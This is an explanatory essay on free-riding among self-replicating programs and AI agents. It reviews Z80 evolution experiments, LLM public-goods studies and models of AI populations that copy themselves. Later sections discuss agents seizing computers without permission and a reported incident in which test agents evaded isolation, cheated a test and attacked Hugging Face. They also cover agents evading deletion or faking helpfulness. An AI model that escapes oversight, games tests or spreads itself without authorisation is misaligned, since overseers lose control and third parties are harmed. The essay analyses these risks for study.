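Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an old processor. None was designed to copy itself, but replicators emerged over time. In each round, the simulation pairs the programs at random and joins each pair into one 64-byte memory that both can read and change. A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. The simulation then cuts the memory in half and returns both halves to the population.

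Every instruction uses one unit of energy. Each program receives 24 units per round and can store up to 255. In a pair, each program's chance of running the next instruction is proportional to its share of the pair's total energy. An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner, but normally only 80% of it reaches the program that ran it and the rest is lost.

Suppose that copying uses 11 units, which is enough for an efficient replicator, and that a thief takes 16 units from its partner once per round. Two programs that don't steal gain 13 units each. A thief paired with a non-thief gains 25.8, while its victim loses 3. Two thieves gain 9.8 each. Stealing therefore adds 12.8 units whatever the partner does, just as cheating on a public good with constant returns brings the same advantage at every frequency of cheaters. If growth depended only on these payoffs, thieves would take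 over.

Yet stealing became rare in the main runs, which had continual mutation and lasted 6 million rounds. Jha and colleagues then made STEAL easier to evolve and harder to break by shortening it from two bytes to one. They ran ten populations for every combination of four transfer efficiencies, from 25% to 95%, and six theft sizes. The average share of stealing programs was between 17% and 21% at every efficiency. It varied more with theft size, but with no clear trend.

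| Energy taken per theft | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of stealing programs | 11% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 23% | 30% |

The share of thieves in individual populations may have been far from these averages of about one in five. If the reported standard errors come from the individual runs, the share had a standard deviation of 26 to 29 percentage points between runs at the same efficiency. With an average near 20%, a spread that wide is possible only if thieves were the majority in at least some runs.

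Stealing also differs from plain free-riding because the programs don't make a common good. Each has its own energy, and a thief takes some of its partner's and destroys a fifth of what it takes. The programs that Jha and colleagues call cooperators still overwrite their partners, and they cooperate only in that they don't take the partner's energy. This can benefit a program's own lineage, because a new copy inherits the energy left in the half it occupies. If a thief copies itself, its theft has only moved energy from its offspring to itself, minus the fifth that was destroyed.

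### Do thieves starve themselves?

One possible explanation is that thieves waste so much energy that they can't finish copying. Jha and colleagues tested this without mutation. They started with random programs, put working replicators into 1% of the population and, independently, put the STEAL instruction into 1%. After a million rounds, thieves still made up less than 20% of the population, and stealing was much less common when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

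That drop fits the pair's energy budget. A pair with no stored energy has 48 units to use in a round. If a thief needs 11 steps to copy itself and steals at every step, the pair loses one unit plus a fifth of the theft each time. Thefts of 16 units use up 46.2 units, so the thief can just finish copying itself. Thefts of 32 would use up 81.4, so the pair runs out of energy first.

But the larger set of runs suggests that starvation isn't the main limit. By the same arithmetic, a thief that receives 95% of the energy it steals can finish copying even with thefts of 64, while one that receives only 25% can't finish with thefts of 8 or more. Thieves should therefore have done much better at the higher efficiency, but they averaged 20% at the higher efficiency and 21% at the lower. Energy saved from earlier rounds may have kept many inefficient thieves going.

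The mutation-free test was also only a partial test of invasion, because the thieves entered a population of mostly random code rather than established replicators that didn't steal.

### The order of theft and copying

The other explanation is that programs that don't steal can overwrite thieves before the thieves benefit from stealing. In one recorded encounter, a non-stealing program with 200 units met a thief with 157. Two thefts put the thief ahead, but the first program was already writing over the thief's code, which Tierra's rules would have prevented, and it went on to replace that code with its own.

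Jha and colleagues studied the effect of timing in a simpler model of 1,000 individuals, each of which always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. In a mixed pair, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. One member of each pair also replaces the other with a copy of itself, and each member's chance of being the one copied equals its share of the pair's energy. Changing only the order of the payoffs and the replacement reverses the result.

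| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| Interact, choose the winner by the new energy levels, copy | Defectors take over |
| Choose the winner by the old energy levels, interact, copy | Cooperators take over |
| Choose the winner by the old energy levels, copy, interact | Cooperators take over |

In the first case, a defector can immediately use what it takes to improve its chance of copying itself. In the second, the winner's strategy ends up in both places and keeps both payoffs, whichever side defected. Exploiting a cooperator therefore brings no special advantage, while pairs of cooperators gain energy and pairs of defectors lose it. In the third, the members of a pair are already identical when they interact, which amounts to complete assortment even though the simulation pairs individuals at random.

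The researchers also let the order of events evolve along with the strategy. Cooperators took over when a pair of defectors lost energy or broke even. When each defector in a pair gained a unit, cooperators kept a substantial share of the population but didn't eliminate the defectors.

Stealing did spread widely in one version of the full simulation, where programs with more than 128 units of energy received no more from the environment, the richer program always ran first, and programs interacted only with their neighbours. When each theft took 16 units, a large part of the population stole. Theft may have been less harmful here because a robbed program that fell below 128 units could receive energy from the environment again. Jha and colleagues found that programs kept using STEAL in settings where it raised the population's total energy.

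In the part of the study closest to a public good, a program could solve an arithmetic problem that rewarded only itself or a joint one that rewarded both partners. Each partner earned six times the usual energy income if both solved the joint problem and five times if both worked alone. In a mixed pair, the solo worker earned seven times the usual income and its partner only twice. Working alone therefore earned a program more whatever its partner did, but the programs came to solve mostly the joint problem. They solved it more often when they interacted only with neighbours, and far less often when they had to find their own way to pass on a number that it required.

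Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of machine code and a simplified dilemma. They also let every program read and change all of its partner's memory, which many computer systems would prevent. Programs can run out of energy or become garbled, but the population can't shrink because the simulation always cuts a pair back into two programs. The experiment therefore can't show whether thieves would drive the population extinct.

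### How much language models contribute

Language models already have tendencies from their training, so they don't have to evolve a strategy from random bytes. Experimenters can also change the models' behavior with a prompt.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents running on the same model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven shared one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Agents could also choose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and one where they couldn't.

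| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People contributed an average of 18.3 tokens in the experiment on which the researchers based the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason before answering, the o1 and o3-mini models in the table, often fail to sustain cooperation. The difference between the two groups of models is clear, but they differ in more than reasoning. o3-mini's average contribution rose with more reasoning, although the high setting had only one run. These models are now old, so their contribution rates may be weak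 evidence about current ones.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used three newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to design a strategy described as "collective", "selfish" or a synonym of either, and then to write it as a short program. The program received as input how many others had contributed in earlier rounds, but not which ones. The researchers then tested each program against every possible sequence of choices by its three opponents over seven rounds.

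| Model | Contribution rate, collective prompt | Contribution rate, selfish prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

The prompt made a larger difference than the choice of model. These rates weight every possible sequence equally, including many that would rarely occur, so they don't predict how often the strategies would contribute when playing each other.

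### Imitation among simulated users

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the users' programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared its payoff with another random user's and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude.

The researchers repeated this for three games. The first was a public-goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, a collective-risk game, everyone benefited if at least half the group contributed. In the third, a common-pool game, players harvested a stock that could regrow unless they took too much. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

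| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Larger groups did worse in all three games. In the public-goods game, this was partly because the multiplier stayed at 2, so a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. The experiment therefore can't show how group size would affect the results if this return stayed the same.

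Willis and colleagues suggest that collective users survived in small groups because some groups consisted entirely of them and did very well. If lucky groupings were the main cause, averaging each user's payoff over more games should have weakened the effect. But when they increased the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, the share of collective users in the public-goods game stayed at 40%. Collective users may also have survived because the strategies respond to earlier rounds. A single contributor is a large part of a group of four, so its choice can keep others contributing, but it hardly changes the total in a group of 64.

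The share of selfish users can also overstate the share of cheaters. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, Gemini users made up 84% of the population, and about half of them used the selfish prompt, yet welfare was 91%. In these small groups, Gemini's selfish strategies took little enough to preserve the stock.

No combination of model and attitude took over completely. The population hovered around an attractor, a mixture to which it tended to return. In the public-goods game with groups of 4, the share of collective users averaged 40% over 100 runs. The reported standard error implies that a typical run ended about 10 percentage points from that average, so the average doesn't come from some runs with only collective users and others with none.

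But the simulation made complete takeover almost impossible. In each generation, every user had a 0.25% chance of switching to a different, randomly chosen model and the same chance of switching attitude, so a variant that disappeared would soon return. Coexistence in these runs is therefore not evidence that each attitude does better when rare.

Imitation was also fairly weak. A user that met someone with an equal payoff copied them half the time, and if the other's payoff was higher by a tenth of the full range, the chance rose only to about 52%. Stronger imitation generally reduced the share of collective users. So the percentages in the table depend on how strongly users follow success and how often they switch at random. The researchers present them as indications of risk, not predictions.

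None of these language-model agents copied itself. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose every agent in their groups, and the agents' earnings had no effect on which model played next. In the other study, simulated users copied each other's choices. A high payoff made a setup more likely to spread, but it didn't provide the computing time to run another copy. There were still 512 users when welfare fell to 4%. A population that had to use resources from the shared pool to copy itself might have shrunk or died out.

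## What would set the share of free-riders among self-copying AI agents

In other tests, AI agents have copied themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) cites 2024 work in which agents copied the file that holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and started a new instance from it. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites a more recent paper that reports language models hacking into computers and replicating there.

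Evolution requires inherited differences that affect how many copies each variant leaves. Hintze argues that a model that reproduces only by copying its weight file exactly can't evolve, because exact copies add no differences.

Hintze built tiny language models that do vary. Each one outputs a piece of code, its genome. A sandbox runs this code to train a new model, which learns to output the same code. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and the copying errors in the other 17 were all lethal. Hintze also added comments, which the computer ignores, to the code. An error in a comment did no harm and passed to all 20 children of the model that carried it. Five of nine leading language models could also write a genome of this kind that replicated. But Hintze judges that a large model still lacks the resources to train its own offspring, and that its computing needs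 would make it hard to spread unnoticed.

Agents with the same weights can have different instructions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) put 20 agents in a market where they answered arithmetic problems. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose instructions were mutated copies of successful agents' instructions. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market didn't directly reward. So inherited differences can affect which agents spread, although the agents in this experiment didn't copy themselves.

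None of this work documents a free population of agents in which inherited differences affect reproduction. Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a prediction made before anyone has observed such a population take off.

### Would selection favour selfish agents?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection and will favour AI systems at people's expense. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They argue that companies and customers choose which AI systems to develop further, as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and mostly want obedient and helpful ones.

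The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels objected in 2026 that this control is already weak. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and some users will select for systems that evade filters. Unlike cattle breeders, AI developers select for intelligence, which could erode their control over the systems they breed.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by thousands of breeders with different aims is still selective breeding. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. He does think it plausible that some AI systems will eventually reproduce without supervision, because of an accident or a malicious user. Attempts to delete them would then favour the variants that are best at avoiding deletion. He expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses,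 not the end of the world.

The two sides disagree about today's AI market but largely agree about agents that copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance doesn't apply to these agents because nobody would be breeding them.

Even so, blind selection doesn't always favour free-riding. In this dispute, a selfish system pursues its own spread at people's expense, while a free-rider exploits other agents. An agent that steals computing time from people and gives it all to its lineage is selfish but not a free-rider.

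Breeders can also produce free-riders by accident. A company that copies the agents with the best individual scores will favour an agent that reads its teammates' notes and writes none, whereas copying whole teams that do well will favour contributors.

### What a lineage could share

Whether free-riders take over depends on what the agents share. The table gives rough judgements for four resources, but no one has measured any of these in a population of self-copying agents.

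| Resource | Does use consume it? | What the producer keeps | Returns | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, a busy processor can't run another copy | Possibly most of it, by running its own copies first | Constant for running copies, diminishing for solving problems | Renting or stealing more |
| Money | Yes | Whatever it doesn't pay into the pool | Constant, once there is enough to pay the next bill | Paid work, fraud |
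| Working notes | No | Little more than a head start | Diminishing, since repeating a discovery adds nothing | The internet, the model's training |
| Tools | The code no, but stolen passwords may stop working if many agents use them | A head start and any part it keeps secret | None until the tool works, then diminishing | Free software |

If an agent uses compute or money only to run more copies of itself, doubling the amount roughly doubles the number of copies. With constant returns like these, the share of free-riders depends only on whether contributors keep more than they give up by contributing. The private share, *e*, depends on how the lineage manages its accounts. If each copy has its own account, free-riders have no pool to exploit. If every copy can spend from a single account, an agent that adds to it gets almost nothing back for itself.

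Bills can make the returns on contributions accelerate at first. If the lineage loses its servers when it can't pay the full rent, a small contribution is useless unless others also pay. Whether contributors persist may then depend on their starting share.

Agents get diminishing returns from the compute they use to solve problems. Crawley and Tanaka cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which, each time agents doubled the amount of text they generated, they completed roughly the same number of additional steps in a simulated cyberattack.

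The square-root formula from the earlier theory shows how much the private share could matter when returns diminish. Suppose contributing lowers an agent's growth by a tenth of what it would be with a full supply, so *c* = 0.1. The last column shows how much of the good would have to come from outside to eliminate the contributors, as a percentage of what a population of contributors would make.

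| Contributor keeps | Contributors at equilibrium | Growth rate (full supply = 1) | Outside supply that eliminates contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | None | 0 | None needed |
| 5% | 4% | 0.20 | 4% |
| 10% | 23% | 0.45 | 20% |
| 15% | 58% | 0.70 | 49% |
| More than 19% | 100% | 0.90 | More than 81% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and aren't forecasts. Under the formula, the share of free-riders can change from almost all to none over a narrow range of *e*, so predicting it would require measuring *e* quite precisely.

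### How many contributors a growing population needs

Crawley and Tanaka ask when a population of agents that take over computers without permission would grow. In their model, *N* agents work together on one attempt to gain access to more computing power. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one. Meanwhile the population loses a fraction *μ* of its agents, for example because people shut them down or their budgets run out. The expected change over one attempt is

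*N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*].

The population grows if the chance of success is above *μ*/*κ*. If every agent worked alone, this chance would be the same in a large population as in a small one. Agents that work together can search more possibilities, so Crawley and Tanaka use

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*).

Here *p*₀ is the chance of success in a group of a tested size *N*₀, and *β* measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. The population grows only if it starts above

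*N*_crit = *N*₀[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*β*).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and *β* is 0.035, so the threshold is about 463 agents. A company that tested only 16 would see that population fail to sustain itself and might wrongly conclude that a larger one would fail too. This threshold resembles the minimum density that yeast needs to survive on sucrose.

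The threshold depends strongly on *β*. Crawley and Tanaka estimated *β* from OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the rest of the example unchanged, these values put the threshold from about 1,780 agents down to 88. Each estimate rests on only three group sizes, and the test didn't involve replication.

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows. Suppose instead that only a fraction *f* of the agents work on the attempt, while all of them use the access it gains. The example then requires 463 contributors, so the whole population must exceed 463/*f*, which is 926 agents if half contribute and 4,630 if a tenth do. Counting the agents without checking how many contribute would therefore overestimate the population's ability to grow.

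Free-riders would probably also multiply faster than contributors. In a group of 463, one more contributor raises the chance of success by only about 0.006 percentage points, so contributors gain almost nothing from their own work unless they get special access.

What happens next depends on whether computers are scarce, and Crawley and Tanaka assume they aren't. If contributors add a tenth fewer copies than free-riders after each success, they need a success rate of 22% to increase in number, which takes about 1,040 contributors. Above that number, they keep increasing however many free-riders there are, because free-riders take nothing that contributors would otherwise use. Free-riders increase faster, though, and eventually make up almost the whole population.

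If the available computers can run only 2,000 agents, free-riders take places that contributors would have filled. Contributors eventually fall below 463, or 23% of a full population. Attempts then succeed too rarely to replace even the free-riders that the population loses, and both types die out. The populations in Schuster and colleagues' chemostat model die out for the same reason. (These results extend Crawley and Tanaka's equations, and they assume that contributors get no special access to what they gain.)

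Free-riders could also help a population that has too many workers. In one version of the model, coordination becomes so difficult in large groups that a population in which every agent works grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 agents. A population of 3,000 workers would therefore shrink, but it could grow if a fifth of them did nothing and stayed out of the way, because the remaining 2,400 could coordinate well enough. MacLean and colleagues' yeast also did better with some non-producers, though for a different reason.

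### Contributions to people

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI instances that either spend a fraction *c* of their resources on helping people or spend everything on copying themselves. Helping people may make them better able to support AI systems, but lineages that never help can use that support too. If all lineages share the support equally, it gives helpers no advantage over their competitors.

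Helpers gain an advantage if people reward them in particular. In the model, a disaster such as a failure of shared infrastructure sometimes hits a whole lineage, and people restore some of its instances. Let *d* be the chance of a disaster in each generation of AI, and *t* the chance that people restore an instance that helped. They restore one that didn't help with probability 1 − *t*. Let *h* be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's capacity to restore it. If people give no other rewards, selection favours lineages that help a fraction of the time equal to

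*d*/*c* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *t* + *h*)/(2*t* − 1).

A negative result means selection favours no helping at all. With *d* = 5%, *c* = 10% and no capacity for self-repair, the favoured fraction is 50% if people always restore the right instances, 18% if *t* is 80%, and zero if *t* is below about 74%. Self-repair acts like an outside supply of a public good. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours no helping once a lineage's capacity to repair itself reaches about 53% of people's capacity to restore it.

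Here every instance in a lineage inherits the same probability of helping, whereas the yeast mixtures contain separate contributing and cheating strains. The helpers protect the lineage in a disaster. This works only if instances choose independently. If they all made the same choice at once, the lineage would do best by always helping or never helping. Copies of one model in similar situations may well make similar choices.

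Lo and Zhao also treat the effort of rewarding helpers as a public good, since people may benefit from it without contributing. If everyone benefits equally, the model predicts that people who make the effort disappear. If those who make the effort benefit more, their share can grow, but only if it starts large enough. With the values above, if some people target perfectly and the rest restore instances at random, about 49% have to target before selection favours any helping by AI. This part of the model seems less realistic, because people don't have to inherit the habit of evaluating AI systems and can agree to pay for evaluation together.

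Agents might also restore each other. A mass shutdown could wipe out a lineage with few contributors, just as severe dilution wiped out Sanchez and Gore's mixed yeast cultures. If the surviving contributors restored only other contributors, the contributors' share would rise after each shutdown. Nobody has tested this in AI agents.

### A message board that agents shared

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI found a way to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They used the shared board mainly to look for ways to cheat the test, and this led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

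The average was about 58 messages and files per agent, but an average can't show how many agents read the board without adding anything useful. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. That indicates some concentration of coordination, but assignment counts don't measure who did the work, so the share of free-riders can't be determined from these figures.

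Contributing did put some agents' own tasks at risk. Several ran risky experiments to get information for the others. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left, because they had less to lose. Another agent removed an experiment it had prepared because the risk to its own task seemed too high. A few agents helped others in exchange for help.

The incident also can't show what selection would favour. OpenAI had launched the agents for a test, so an agent didn't leave more copies by using the board without contributing. A researcher told METR that earlier training to work with other agents might explain why they cooperated. METR relied heavily on AI to read the records, and warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

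### How agents differ from microbes

**Copying is nearly exact.** This should make free-riders rarer, at least at first. If one copy in a million became a free-rider, a lineage that had made 10,000 copies would have about a 1% chance of containing one. But a free-rider's copies would be just as exact, so once it appeared, copying errors would hardly slow its spread. Such errors would also rarely give contributors a new defence against it.

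Exact copying also helps contributors if copies of the same agent mostly share with each other. In the example with *c* = 0.1, contributors that keep 5% of the good settle at 4% of the population when agents share at random. An assortment of 0.15 has the same effect as raising the share they keep to just over 19%, which is enough for contributors to take over. Open pools would reduce this advantage, because agents from other lineages could use them too.

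**Reading information does not use it up**, so free-riders can become more common but do less harm. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one contribution is enough for everyone, a contribution cost of 0.1 leads to an equilibrium with 23% contributors in a group of ten but only 2.3% in a group of a hundred. Both groups average about 2.3 contributors, and the chance of having none is 8% in the smaller group and 10% in the larger. If one agent's note can help any number of readers, a large population can therefore be almost entirely free-riders and still be well supplied with notes.

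Agents sharing a board can still crowd each other out by posting too much. On the July board, the message list grew so long that some agents set up separate mailboxes. An agent that fills a shared board with useless notes does more harm than one that only reads it.

**Agents can change their behaviour.** The same model can contribute or free-ride depending on its instructions, as Willis and colleagues showed with their prompts. An agent might also change in response to what others do, without new instructions.

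The direction of this effect depends on what makes agents contribute. If they contribute when the good is scarce, much as yeast adjusts its invertase to the sugar supply, more agents start contributing as soon as there is a shortage, and the population is less likely to collapse. If agents contribute only when they see others contributing, a few free-riders could make many contributors stop. In either case, we couldn't tell from the share of agents contributing today how many would contribute after the supply changed.

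**Agents can exclude others.** A bacterium can limit its siderophore to cells with the right receptor, but an agent has more options, such as requiring a password or checking another agent's record. Exclusion favours contributors because more of what they make returns to them or reaches other contributors. It works better for compute and money than for notes, since an agent that has read a note can pass it on.

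Agents can exclude free-riders only if they can recognise each other. After an agent on the July board accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign messages with cryptographic keys. METR found that at least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them, and that one agent seemed to act on a signed message without checking the signature. A valid signature shows who wrote a message, but not whether that agent contributes.

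Checking contributions takes effort, so agents might leave it to others, which would make checking a public good too. Inaccurate checks could also favour agents that only appear to contribute. Lo and Zhao similarly conclude that when people evaluate AI systems imperfectly, strong penalties can make looking helpful or evading control a better strategy for an AI system than being helpful.

**People or agents can design changes.** Random errors usually break a program, as they did in Hintze's models, but a designer can remove the code that makes an agent contribute and leave the rest working. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing variants from Lamarckian evolution (in which later models or agents inherit what earlier ones learned) and from changes that agents direct themselves.

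Design makes both free-riders and defences against them appear sooner. If payoffs stay the same and the population has only one stable mixture, design changes how quickly the population reaches that mixture but not the mixture itself. If the outcome depends on the starting mix, design can change it, because a person can launch thousands of copies at once and push the population past its tipping point in either direction, while a single mutant may be too rare to spread.

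Designers can also change the payoffs, for example by giving every copy its own account or limiting the pool to agents that contribute. A designer that wants the whole lineage to grow would have reason to do this, but one that cares only about its own copies would do better to keep the pool open and stop contributing, unless it gets back more from its contributions than it puts in.
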